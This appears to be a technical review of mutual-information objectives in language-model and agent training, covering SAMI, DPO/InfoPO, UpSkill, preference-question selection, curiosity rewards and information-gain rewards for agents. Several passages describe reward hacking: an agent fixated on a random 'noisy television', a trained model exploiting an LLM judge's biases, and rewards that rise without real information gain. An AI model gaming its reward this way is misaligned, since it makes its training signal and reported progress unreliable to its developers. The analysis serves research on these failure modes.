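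### Why a model that swaps its principles scores 1 bit

Suppose the two constitutions are "be brief" and "be lengthy", each used half the time. The table compares four models, assuming that each behaves the same way every time.

| Model | Response to "be brief" | Response to "be lengthy" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both | Short | Long | 1 |
| Swaps them | Long | Short | 1 |
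| Marks them | Medium, starting "The post" | Medium, starting "This post" | 1 |
| Ignores them | Medium | Medium | 0 |

In the first three cases, an observer who knows the model's habits can always tell which constitution it received, and the tie comes from the objective.

What favours the right assignment is the starting point. If a model follows the principle with probability a and does the opposite otherwise, the mutual information is

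I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a),

and its slope is log₂[a/(1 − a)]. At a = 60% and at a = 40%, the information is the same, 0.029 bits. But the slope is positive at 60%, so raising the information leads towards following the principle every time, and negative at 40%, where it leads towards always doing the opposite. At exactly 50%, the slope is zero.

SAMI relies on the original model already tending to follow the constitution it is given. Its positive examples are the model's own responses under each constitution, and a model trained on a great deal of text already tends to write shorter responses when told to be brief. Training strengthens that tendency, but it also strengthens mistakes, because if the model wrote a long response to "be brief", SAMI treats that response as the correct match.

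Fränken and colleagues also keep the model close to its starting point. Each round restarts from the original weights, and the last round takes only six gradient steps for the smaller models and twelve for Llama-3-70B. A few small steps can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but probably can't teach it a new code. Longer training can make the model produce gibberish. In the dialogue experiment, they also discarded responses that began with an apology, so the training data reflected human judgement about good responses.

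SAMI's reported limitations are a bias towards long responses, the need for principles that offer enough contrast, and the need for "at least a weak initial connection" between principles and behaviour. The initial connection matters because of the slope described above.

A follow-up study, Govande's *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), supports this. Govande found that responses from the untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave too little signal, and used responses from its instruction-tuned version instead. GPT-4 then preferred SAMI to direct preference optimisation, a standard method described below, in 57.5% of comparisons when it judged how well responses followed the principles. When it judged overall quality without seeing the principles, the win rate was about 50%. SAMI made the model easier to steer but no better by default, as we should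 expect from an objective that gives "be lengthy" the same weight as "be brief".

Equal weighting may also explain a weak result in mathematics. Govande trained Mistral-7B with two principles, to think step by step and to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. SAMI raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the step-by-step answers raised it by 3.2. Only step-by-step thinking is likely to help with the answer, but SAMI's objective gives a bit of information about LaTeX the same weight as a bit about reasoning.

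*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined a SAMI-style term with reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter model. It also used mutual-information estimates to choose among sets of principles before training. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 6.9 points, a relative gain of 51%. Those figures imply a rise from about 14% to 21%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model giving more answers in a usable format.

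### Direct preference optimisation as InfoNCE

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one that annotators chose and one that they rejected, without a separate reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a fixed reference model, usually its starting version. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

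where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) and β is a scale. The loss is low when training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO is a way of maximising the mutual information between an answer and a label that records whether it was chosen or rejected. If the critic is f(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the InfoNCE loss with the chosen answer as the positive and the rejected answer as the only negative is exactly the DPO loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) had already derived DPO as a special case of an InfoNCE-type loss with two answers.

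The algebra is correct, but the interpretation has several problems. With two candidates (K = 2), the log K ceiling limits the estimate to 1 bit. This is harmless in itself, because a two-valued label has at most 1 bit of entropy, but it means the objective can measure only how well answers reveal the label, which is a small part of what makes an answer good.

The negatives are a more serious problem. InfoNCE requires them to come from the overall distribution of answers, chosen and rejected together. Xiao and colleagues treat rejected answers as draws from the reference model. But even if both answers in a pair came from that model, the rejected one lost the comparison, so it is not a typical draw.

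For example, suppose 90% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones are correct, independently of each other, and correctness is the only difference the critic can see. The mutual information between correctness and the label is 0.53 bits. With the best critic and properly drawn negatives, InfoNCE gives 0.27 bits, which is a valid lower bound. With rejected answers as negatives, it gives 0.74 bits, which is above the true value and so not a lower bound.

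*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes several related methods as estimating a divergence between the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. This interpretation fits the data better and does not require the rejected answers to be typical.

Ordinary DPO also does not maximise mutual information in the sense that SAMI does. Its answers and labels come from a fixed dataset, so the information between them is constant. Training changes only the critic, which is built from the language model.

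### InfoPO's loss and results

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Xiao and colleagues wanted to fix this known problem, and in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) they found that the decline tends to persist. Among the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less probable in each of the next three passes.

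InfoPO replaces InfoNCE with the NWJ bound, which gives the loss

L = −log π(chosen) + π(rejected)/π₀(rejected).

The first term is the usual loss for fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The second penalises the rejected answer, but its gradient shrinks as that answer becomes less probable. The second term cannot fall below zero, and it starts at 1 if training starts from the reference model. In that case, the average log-probability of the chosen answers cannot fall by more than 1 nat without raising the loss above its starting value, whereas DPO has no such limit.

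The table shows some of the results on mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions. SimPO and CPO are two other variants of DPO.

| Model | Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 21.8 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CPO | 33.1 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 22.2 | 2.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral-7B | InfoPO | 32.1 | 2.8 | 21.6 |
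| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 38.7 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CPO | 46.9 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 31.5 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | InfoPO | 49.1 | 4.7 | 26.6 |

InfoPO did best on all seven benchmarks with Llama and on five of seven with Mistral. CPO, which also adds a fine-tuning term for the chosen answers, came close to InfoPO on GSM8K, so that term probably accounts for much of the gain in mathematics. The term cannot explain InfoPO's large lead over CPO on AlpacaEval 2.

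These results do not support the theory behind the loss. If rejected answers really were draws from the reference model, the average of the second term would be

Σ π₀(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) = Σ π(y) = 1,

whatever the model did. The term would give no gradient on average, and InfoPO would reduce to fine-tuning on the chosen answers. It can learn from the rejected answers only because they break the assumption that makes the loss a bound on mutual information.

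*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also gives reasons for caution. It cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. It also cites earlier work which found that a drop in the probability of chosen answers is harmful mainly when the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

### What the information term does in the methods of 2026

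Some newer methods use mutual information to adjust preference training without maximising it. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, calculate the pointwise mutual information between a prompt x and an answer y:

PMI = log[π(y|x)/π(y)].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the density ratio for a single pair, as estimated by the model. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt, so its PMI is low.

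Their method, RMiPO, requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a margin γ. If Δ is the chosen answer's PMI minus the rejected answer's, the margin is

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) e^(−max(0, Δ)).

The margin is at its maximum when the rejected answer fits the prompt at least as well as the chosen one, so training pushes harder on those pairs. It pushes less on pairs that the model already separates by relevance. If the chosen answer leads by 2 nats, for example, the margin is only 14% of the way from its minimum to its maximum.

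Using mutual information this way is safer than making it the goal. An answer that repeats the prompt would have a high PMI, but the annotators still decide which answer to favour, so a misleading PMI changes only how strongly the model is trained towards that answer. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on the conversation benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with 15–20% lower training costs. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses mutual information as a diagnostic, to find pairs in which the model relates one answer to the query much more strongly than the other.

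Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, do maximise an information term. Their model receives a set of weights W with each prompt, such as 70% for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness. They found that an earlier method often gave similar answers under different weights. Their method, MI-EPO, splits its objective into two parts:

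I(Y;W|X) + Σ w_k I(Y;C_k|X,W),

where w_k is the weight on goal k and C_k is the feedback on that goal. For the second part, they use DPO with feedback from a separate reward model for each goal. For the first, they compare the weights that produced an answer with one other set drawn at random, and train the model to make the answer less probable under the other set. This part uses no feedback about quality.

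On its own, MI-EPO's information term, I(Y;W|X), would have SAMI's symmetry problem, because a model that became more cautious when asked to be more helpful would score just as well as one that became more helpful. The feedback in MI-EPO distinguishes between these two models, so the information term only has to make answers differ across preference weights. But the term also rewards differences where none are needed. The capital of France is the same under any weights, so the model can raise I(Y;W|X) on that question only by changing the wording or giving a worse answer.

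### UpSkill's reward for revealing a strategy

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tends to make a model's attempts more alike. *BODHI* (2026) found that this narrowing affects the meaning of what models write as well as the style. The loss of variety matters when a user can try several answers and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

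Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapt skill discovery to this problem. They put a strategy number z, from 1 to 5, in front of each question. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and another for an answer that reveals the number:

r = Σ log [p(token | z) / average of p(token | z′) over all five strategies].

The sum is over the tokens in the answer, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. If a token has a probability of 90% under strategy 2 and 10% under each of the other four, the average is 26%, and the token adds log₂(0.90/0.26), or 1.79 bits, to the sum for an answer under strategy 2. Testing the model involves generating one answer under each strategy.

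The table shows results on 500 GSM8K problems, using the run with the highest pass@5 for each method.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | None | 53.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Correctness only | 58.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Correctness and information | 64.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 77.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Correctness only | 84.2 | 93.2 |
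| Llama 3.1-8B | Correctness and information | 78.0 | 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | None | 31.2 | 70.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Correctness only | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Correctness and information | 20.4 | 60.6 |

Shah and colleagues report average gains of about 3% in pass@k for Qwen and Llama, based on the mean of each method's successful runs. Comparing the best runs gives a similar gain for Qwen but only 0.8 points for Llama, or four problems out of 500. Llama's best run with the information reward was also 6.2 points worse on single attempts than its best run without it. Models trained with the information reward did not generally do better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than those trained without it.

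The third model, which its developers had trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, got worse on every measure and often got stuck repeating a word or phrase. Shah and colleagues suggest that its small size and heavy earlier training made it fragile. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse. With that penalty and no reward for correctness, pass@5 was 0.8 points higher than the original model's.

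The information reward alone, without any correct answers to learn from, raised Qwen's pass@5 by 5.2 points and its pass@1 from 53.4% to 61.6%. Greater variety does not directly explain better single attempts, so some of the gain may come from side effects such as clearer formatting.

The reward is also a biased estimate of mutual information, although Shah and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The exact calculation would weight each strategy by its probability given the earlier tokens. If the first word has already revealed the strategy, later words add no information. UpSkill gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, so it can reward an answer repeatedly for the same information. On average, this makes the reward an upper bound on the mutual information, and training can raise that bound without raising the mutual information.

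The error can be large. With five strategies, mutual information is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, but the reward averaged 8.05 near the end of one Qwen run. Another Qwen run averaged 0.43 and had a higher pass@5 (93.0% versus 91.2%).

### Strategies that differ only in style

Shah and colleagues support the method with a lemma about pass@k. Let F be the fraction of the possible improvement that the strategies achieve, so that F = 1 would mean at least one attempt always succeeds. Then

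1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ F ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I),

where I is the mutual information between strategy and answer on a given question, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on I. The lemma assumes that choosing a strategy at random gives the same answers as the original model. It also assumes that strategies which write differently succeed at different rates:

|a_z − a| ≥ η × (distance between strategy z and the original model),

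where a_z and a are their success rates, the distance is between their distributions of answers, and η is greater than zero.

Using strategies with different success rates can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time, so at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If one strategy solves it 90% of the time and the other 10%, their average is still 50%, but trying each once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. F is then 0.64.

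Now suppose that one strategy writes in English and the other in Spanish, and each solves the problem half the time. The language reveals the strategy, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two strategies. But trying both still succeeds 75% of the time, as before. The second assumption fails because the answers are far apart while the success rates are equal, so the lower bound no longer holds. The upper bound doesn't need that assumption. The lemma shows that this kind of improvement requires some mutual information, but mutual information guarantees the improvement only under the second assumption.

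The assumption often looks doubtful in the trained models. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase. One Qwen model's strategies included answering in Spanish, Chinese and programming syntax. In the paper's main example, two strategies solve a laundry problem with the same three calculations, but one first introduces letters for the unknown amounts. Some training runs collapsed because the model learned a different kind of gibberish for each strategy.

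Style can still affect success, since a model may reason better in one language than another. In a simpler test, UpSkill also produced real differences in approach. A small network had to combine two of three digits to make the third, and its strategies came to use different operations more often. The information reward raised pass@5 from 79% to 90% but lowered pass@1 from 79% to 39%. The benefit disappeared in a later test that penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With the same penalty and a weaker starting model, a well-chosen information reward still raised pass@5 by about 3% on average.

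Shah and colleagues also tried to encourage differences in meaning by measuring the mutual information between the strategy and a numerical summary of the whole answer. They used KSG, the nearest-neighbour estimator, with only 30 answers per question, and the noisy estimates often destabilised training. The estimator caused this instability, but a better one would still reward any difference the summary captured, useful or not.

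*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that common measures of diversity in wording or meaning do not reliably detect different approaches to a mathematics problem. This remained true for recent training methods designed to preserve diversity. A language-model judge could rate differences in approach well enough for evaluation, but when its ratings became the training reward, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's biases instead of finding new approaches.

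## Information gain as a reward for asking and exploring

SAMI and UpSkill train a language model to reveal something through its answers. Designers also use mutual information to reward an agent for finding something out by asking a question, trying an action or reading a document. The information gain of one such step is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about an unknown.

### What a yes-or-no question is worth

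Let θ be the unknown and A the answer to a question. The expected information gain is the mutual information between them:

I(θ;A) = H(θ) − H(θ|A) = H(A) − H(A|θ).

Suppose one of eight keys opens a door and each is equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. Asking "Is it one of these four?" gains 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no question can gain. Asking "Is it this one?" gains only 0.54 bits, because the answer is probably no. If the person who answers is wrong 10% of the time, the gain from the first question falls to 0.53 bits, and if the person is guessing, it falls to zero.

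As measured by H(A) − H(A|θ), a question is best when the asker cannot predict the answer but someone who knew θ could give it with certainty.

### Preference questions and volume removal

In active reward learning, a robot chooses which questions to ask a person about what it should do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a person's preferences as a set of weights, θ, on features such as speed and distance from other cars. The robot shows the person two possible trajectories, asks which is better, and updates its belief about the weights. It picks the question with the highest information gain, H(A) − H(A|θ), where H(A) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer and H(A|θ) is the person's own.

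An earlier method, volume removal, scores a question by how much of the robot's belief the answer is expected to rule out. If P(A) is the probability the robot gives to answer A, the score is 1 − Σ P(A)². The score is highest when the robot considers all answers equally likely, even if that is only because the person would be guessing.

| Question | Volume removal score | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
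|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two trajectories, each clearly better under half of the plausible weights | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best under volume removal. They also give a more realistic example, a question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. The question splits the plausible speeds in half, but hardly anyone could answer it.

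In their simulations, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal on all four tasks. They then tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

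The robot can also use the method to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a penalty, and the robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. But the designer then has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

These results depend on a good model of the robot's uncertainty, which is harder to get when the reward model is a neural network. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, represented uncertainty by training several networks from different starting points. They compared information gain with a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that predict a given answer. The simpler score led to better behaviour on 10 of 16 tasks, and random questions did better than information gain on six. Many of the differences were small, and each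 result was an average of only three runs. When Shin and colleagues instead represented uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, information gain did better than the simpler score on nine tasks. The results are therefore better evidence about these ways of approximating uncertainty than about information gain itself.

### Questions that cannot change the best behaviour

Even when it is computed exactly, information gain can favour the wrong question. Suppose a wheeled robot will work in a flat with no stairs. The robot is 80% sure that its owner wants it to be careful rather than fast, but has no idea whether the owner would want it to use stairs or a lift. The owner will answer any question truthfully.

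| Question | Information gain about preferences (bits) | Chance that the robot then behaves as the owner wants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Stairs or lift?" | 1 | 80 |
| "Careful or fast?" | 0.72 | 100 |

Information gain picks the question about stairs, although the answer can't affect anything the robot will do.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, address this problem. An acquisition function is a rule for scoring possible questions. Theirs lets the designer supply an alignment metric, f(w,w′), which measures how similar two sets of weights are in the respect that matters. The robot asks the question after which two sets of weights, drawn at random from its updated belief, should be most similar on average:

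score = Σ E[P(A|w) P(A|w′) f(w,w′)] / P(A).

The sum is over the possible answers, and E averages over independent draws of w and w′ from the robot's current belief. The robot can therefore score a question without drawing new samples for every possible answer.

In the example, let f be 1 if two sets of weights lead to the same best behaviour in the flat, and 0 otherwise. Before the robot asks anything, two randomly drawn sets agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Asking about care raises this to 1, while asking about stairs leaves it unchanged, so the robot asks about care.

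Ellis and colleagues tested three alignment metrics:

- **Log-likelihood** measures how well each reward function predicts the answers that a person with the other one would give.
- **EPIC distance** compares reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best.
- **ρ-projection** compares how strongly two reward functions favour each trajectory in a given set.

In each experiment, the system asked questions in one setting and had to use what it learned in another. In one, a simulated arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and what it learned had to work for a different model of arm. Choosing questions by any of the three metrics gave better results than choosing them by information gain, whichever metric Ellis and colleagues used to judge the results. In another, the system asked for comparisons of comments from a Reddit forum about pets' health and was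 tested on comments from a philosophy forum. The two metrics they could apply there, log-likelihood and ρ-projection, again beat information gain. They report improvements of up to 85%.

Simulated people gave all the answers. The comparison also favoured the new method, because its metrics could use examples from the second setting and information gain could not. That extra knowledge may explain some of its advantage.

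The failure comes from the choice of unknown, not from mutual information itself. If the robot measured information about the best behaviour instead of about the weights, the question about stairs would gain 0 bits and the question about care would gain 0.72. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method that similarly seeks information about the differences between policies that might be best. An alignment metric has a further advantage because it can count some mistakes as worse than others.

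### The noisy television

An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment can also use information gain as a reward. The unknown is then how the environment works, and the answer is what the agent observes after an action. Calculating the gain exactly would require a full probability distribution over possible models of the environment, so designers often reward prediction error instead. The agent learns to predict what it will see next and gets more reward when its error is larger.

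The two rewards differ when something is random. Suppose an agent is in a room with a television that shows one of 256 equally likely pictures at every step and a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The agent already knows that the pictures are random.

| What the agent does | Expected surprise (bits) | Surprise left if it knew exactly how everything worked (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
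|---|---|---|---|
| Watches television | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tries the door for the first time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries the door again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a television that shows random pictures. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical paper on such rewards, treats this as reward hacking because watching adds nothing to the value of what the agent knows. Rewards for entropy or novelty have the same weakness, because random pictures have high entropy and rarely repeat.

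In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them video games. In three-quarters of the Atari games, one version of their agent scored more points than an agent that acted at random, although it was never rewarded for points. They suggest this is because game designers tend to place new sights where they want players to go.

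Burda and colleagues did not see the television problem in the games, so they built a test for it. An agent had to find its way through a nine-room maze to a reward in the last room. With only that reward, the agent never got there, but with a bonus for prediction error, it usually learned to reach the reward every time. They then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became much slower, though some agents still succeeded eventually.

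This version of the test matters because the agent controls the noise. One common defence is to predict only features that help identify the agent's own actions, which filters out a television that runs by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that a remote control defeats this defence, because the pictures then depend on the agent's actions.

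*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) separates several causes of prediction error. Error is a useful guide to exploration when it comes from a lack of data. It can also come from randomness, from a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, or from training that fails to find the best model. The paper removes the randomness by having the agent predict the output of a fixed network, which is always the same for the same picture. But the agent could still earn reward by watching a television that kept showing new pictures.

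### Rewarding progress instead of error

Another remedy, which dates back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, is to reward a fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. Random pictures are as hard to predict after a thousand viewings as after ten, so an agent earns no reward for looking at them.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a recent version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation. Another predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

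r = (predicted log error before the update) − (actual log error now).

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised form of this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a constant multiple of that gain. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound does not guarantee that a higher reward means more information.

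The experiment used a car in a valley and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Novelty within an episode (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
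| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error on features linked to actions | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it explored less than several other methods. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's results varied widely across only five runs. In a three-dimensional maze, Hou and colleagues found that LPM covered the most ground in both noisy versions. Without noise, the novelty reward did about as well.

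### Information self-locking

Language-model agents often have to gather information before they can finish a task. A medical agent, for example, must question a patient before choosing a diagnosis. Developers usually reward such agents only for the final result. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward can rise without the agent's questions becoming more informative.

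The problem, called information self-locking, arises because a good question improves the result only if the agent uses the answer. Suppose a question could raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 90%, but the agent uses the answer only one time in ten. Asking then raises the success rate by 4 points instead of 40. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many attempts, so training hardly reinforces asking the question. In turn, an agent that asks poor questions gets few useful answers from which to learn how to update its beliefs.

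Zou and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping an agent's questions fixed and giving the answers to a better reasoner. The link between informative questions and reward became much stronger. The questions had therefore been useful, but the link had looked weaker because the agent used the answers poorly.

In another test, replacing every answer from the simulated patient with "Unknown" lowered the untrained agent's score by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.5. The trained agent's score fell by only 5.5 points, from 61 to 55.5. Training had improved the diagnoses but made them depend less on what the patient said. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often.

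Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as good or bad. A question is good if it yields new evidence and bad if the reply is "I cannot answer". A belief update is good if it raises the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer. If an attempt has two good steps and one bad one, AREW adds λ/2 to the credit for each good step and subtracts λ from the bad one, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The adjustments always sum to zero, so an agent can't raise its total credit by asking more questions.

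AREW scored higher than ordinary training in all 28 comparisons, which covered seven tasks, two language models and two versions of the method, though one gain was only 0.4 points. On a hard troubleshooting task, labelling both questions and updates raised one model's score from 21.3 to 42.3. In theory, the labels only need to be right more often than not, counting the most important steps more heavily. When Zou and colleagues reversed some labels, one score fell from 80.3 to 40 with 10% reversed but only to 65 with 20% reversed, so the results probably vary a lot between runs.

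### CIGPO's reward for each document

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, rewards each step more directly. An agent answers questions by choosing documents to read, and a separate, unchanging language model measures how much each document helps:

reward = log p(correct answer | documents so far) − log p(correct answer | documents before this one).

If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 40%, the reward is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the next one lowers it to 20%, the reward is −0.69. Averaged over questions, the reward would equal the information the documents give about the answer if the model's probabilities were correct. The calculation requires the correct answer, so it works only during training.

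Dou compared the total gain with the outcome in 3,972 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Mean total gain (nats) | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Badly formatted | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Attempts that ended in a correct answer gained the most information, but Dou cautions that their questions may simply have been easier. The attempts also come from several stages of training, which could add to the differences. Badly formatted attempts, which scored nothing for their answers, gained more than wrong ones. Dou takes this as a sign that finding evidence and presenting an answer properly are partly separate skills. The badly formatted attempts also took more turns, and their gain per turn was about the same as for wrong answers.

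CIGPO did prevent a serious training failure. The comparison method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to others at the same question. Without the information reward, the score for answers rose to 0.43 and then fell to zero, because every attempt was badly formatted and received the same penalty, which left GRPO no differences to learn from. With the information reward, the score reached 0.518.

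This result does not show that information itself mattered, because, as Dou suggests, any reward that varied between attempts might have prevented the collapse. The experiment also compared only two attempts at a time, which makes ties more likely, and trained each version only once.

### Rewards that only count new items

Several rewards described in terms of information do not measure it in bits or nats. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, train a model to ask for details a user has left out, such as the budget for a laptop. They start with complete requests, list the facts in each one, and remove some of those facts. They define a question's "information gain" as the number of missing facts it recovers.

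Counting the facts a question recovers can rank questions differently from mutual information. Suppose one question recovers a single fact that could have taken any of 16 equally likely values, which is worth 4 bits. Another recovers three independent yes-or-no facts, each of which the model could have guessed with 90% confidence. Those three facts are worth 1.4 bits in total, but the second question's count is three times as high. However, a count restricted to a list of relevant facts gives no reward for noise.

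*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines information as the logarithm of the number of distinct observations in an attempt. In practice, the program checks whether the text of the latest observation exactly matches that of an earlier one. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "information gain reward" for the overlap between the retrieved text and the correct answer. This overlap rewards relevance, but a search that finds what the agent already knows can still score well.

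### Caps, lookahead, penalties and validity checks

The methods also differ in how they stop an agent from collecting information for its own sake.

| Method | What it treats as information | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dou | Rise in the log-probability of the correct answer | A very wide cap |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of missing facts recovered | Cap on each question; lookahead value |
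| Dupty and colleagues | Number of distinct observations | Penalty for duplicates; no reward for novelty |
| Zou and colleagues | Whether a step brings new evidence | Adjustments that add up to zero; bad labels for invalid steps |

Zhang and colleagues cap the reward for any one question so that a question that recovers many facts does not dominate training. Dou's cap of ±50 only protects against numerical errors, since actual gains ranged from about −17 to 29. A cap of ±0.5 removed nearly all the variation in the reward, and only 2% of the answers were correct. That test also changed how the rewards were scaled, so the cap may not have been the only cause.

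**Lookahead value.** Zhang and colleagues add a second reward, which estimates how good the final answer will be if the conversation continues from a given question, minus a penalty for each further turn. Removing this reward lowered the quality of final answers by 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 but hardly changed the number of facts recovered per turn, so the facts the model collected were less useful. With both rewards, the model asked questions in response to 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. The same model with just an instruction to ask questions asked them in response to 43% of complete requests. However, the simulated users always cooperated, and real people may give partial answers or change their minds.

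**Penalties for duplicates.** Dupty and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an observation repeats, which discourages an agent from retrying impossible actions. They do not reward new observations, because an agent might then seek variety instead of finishing its task. An agent watching random pictures, each one new, would get neither a reward nor a penalty for watching, so only the task reward would give it a reason to leave.

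Dou proposes checking each step and withholding the information reward from malformed ones, but has not yet tried this. Zou and colleagues used a similar check on a customer-service benchmark, labelling invalid tool commands and repeated actions as bad. The agent made far fewer errors and earned more reward, without taking noticeably more turns.

Designers can also use information gain without rewarding it. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to choose which of a search agent's partial attempts to continue when there isn't enough computing power to continue them all.
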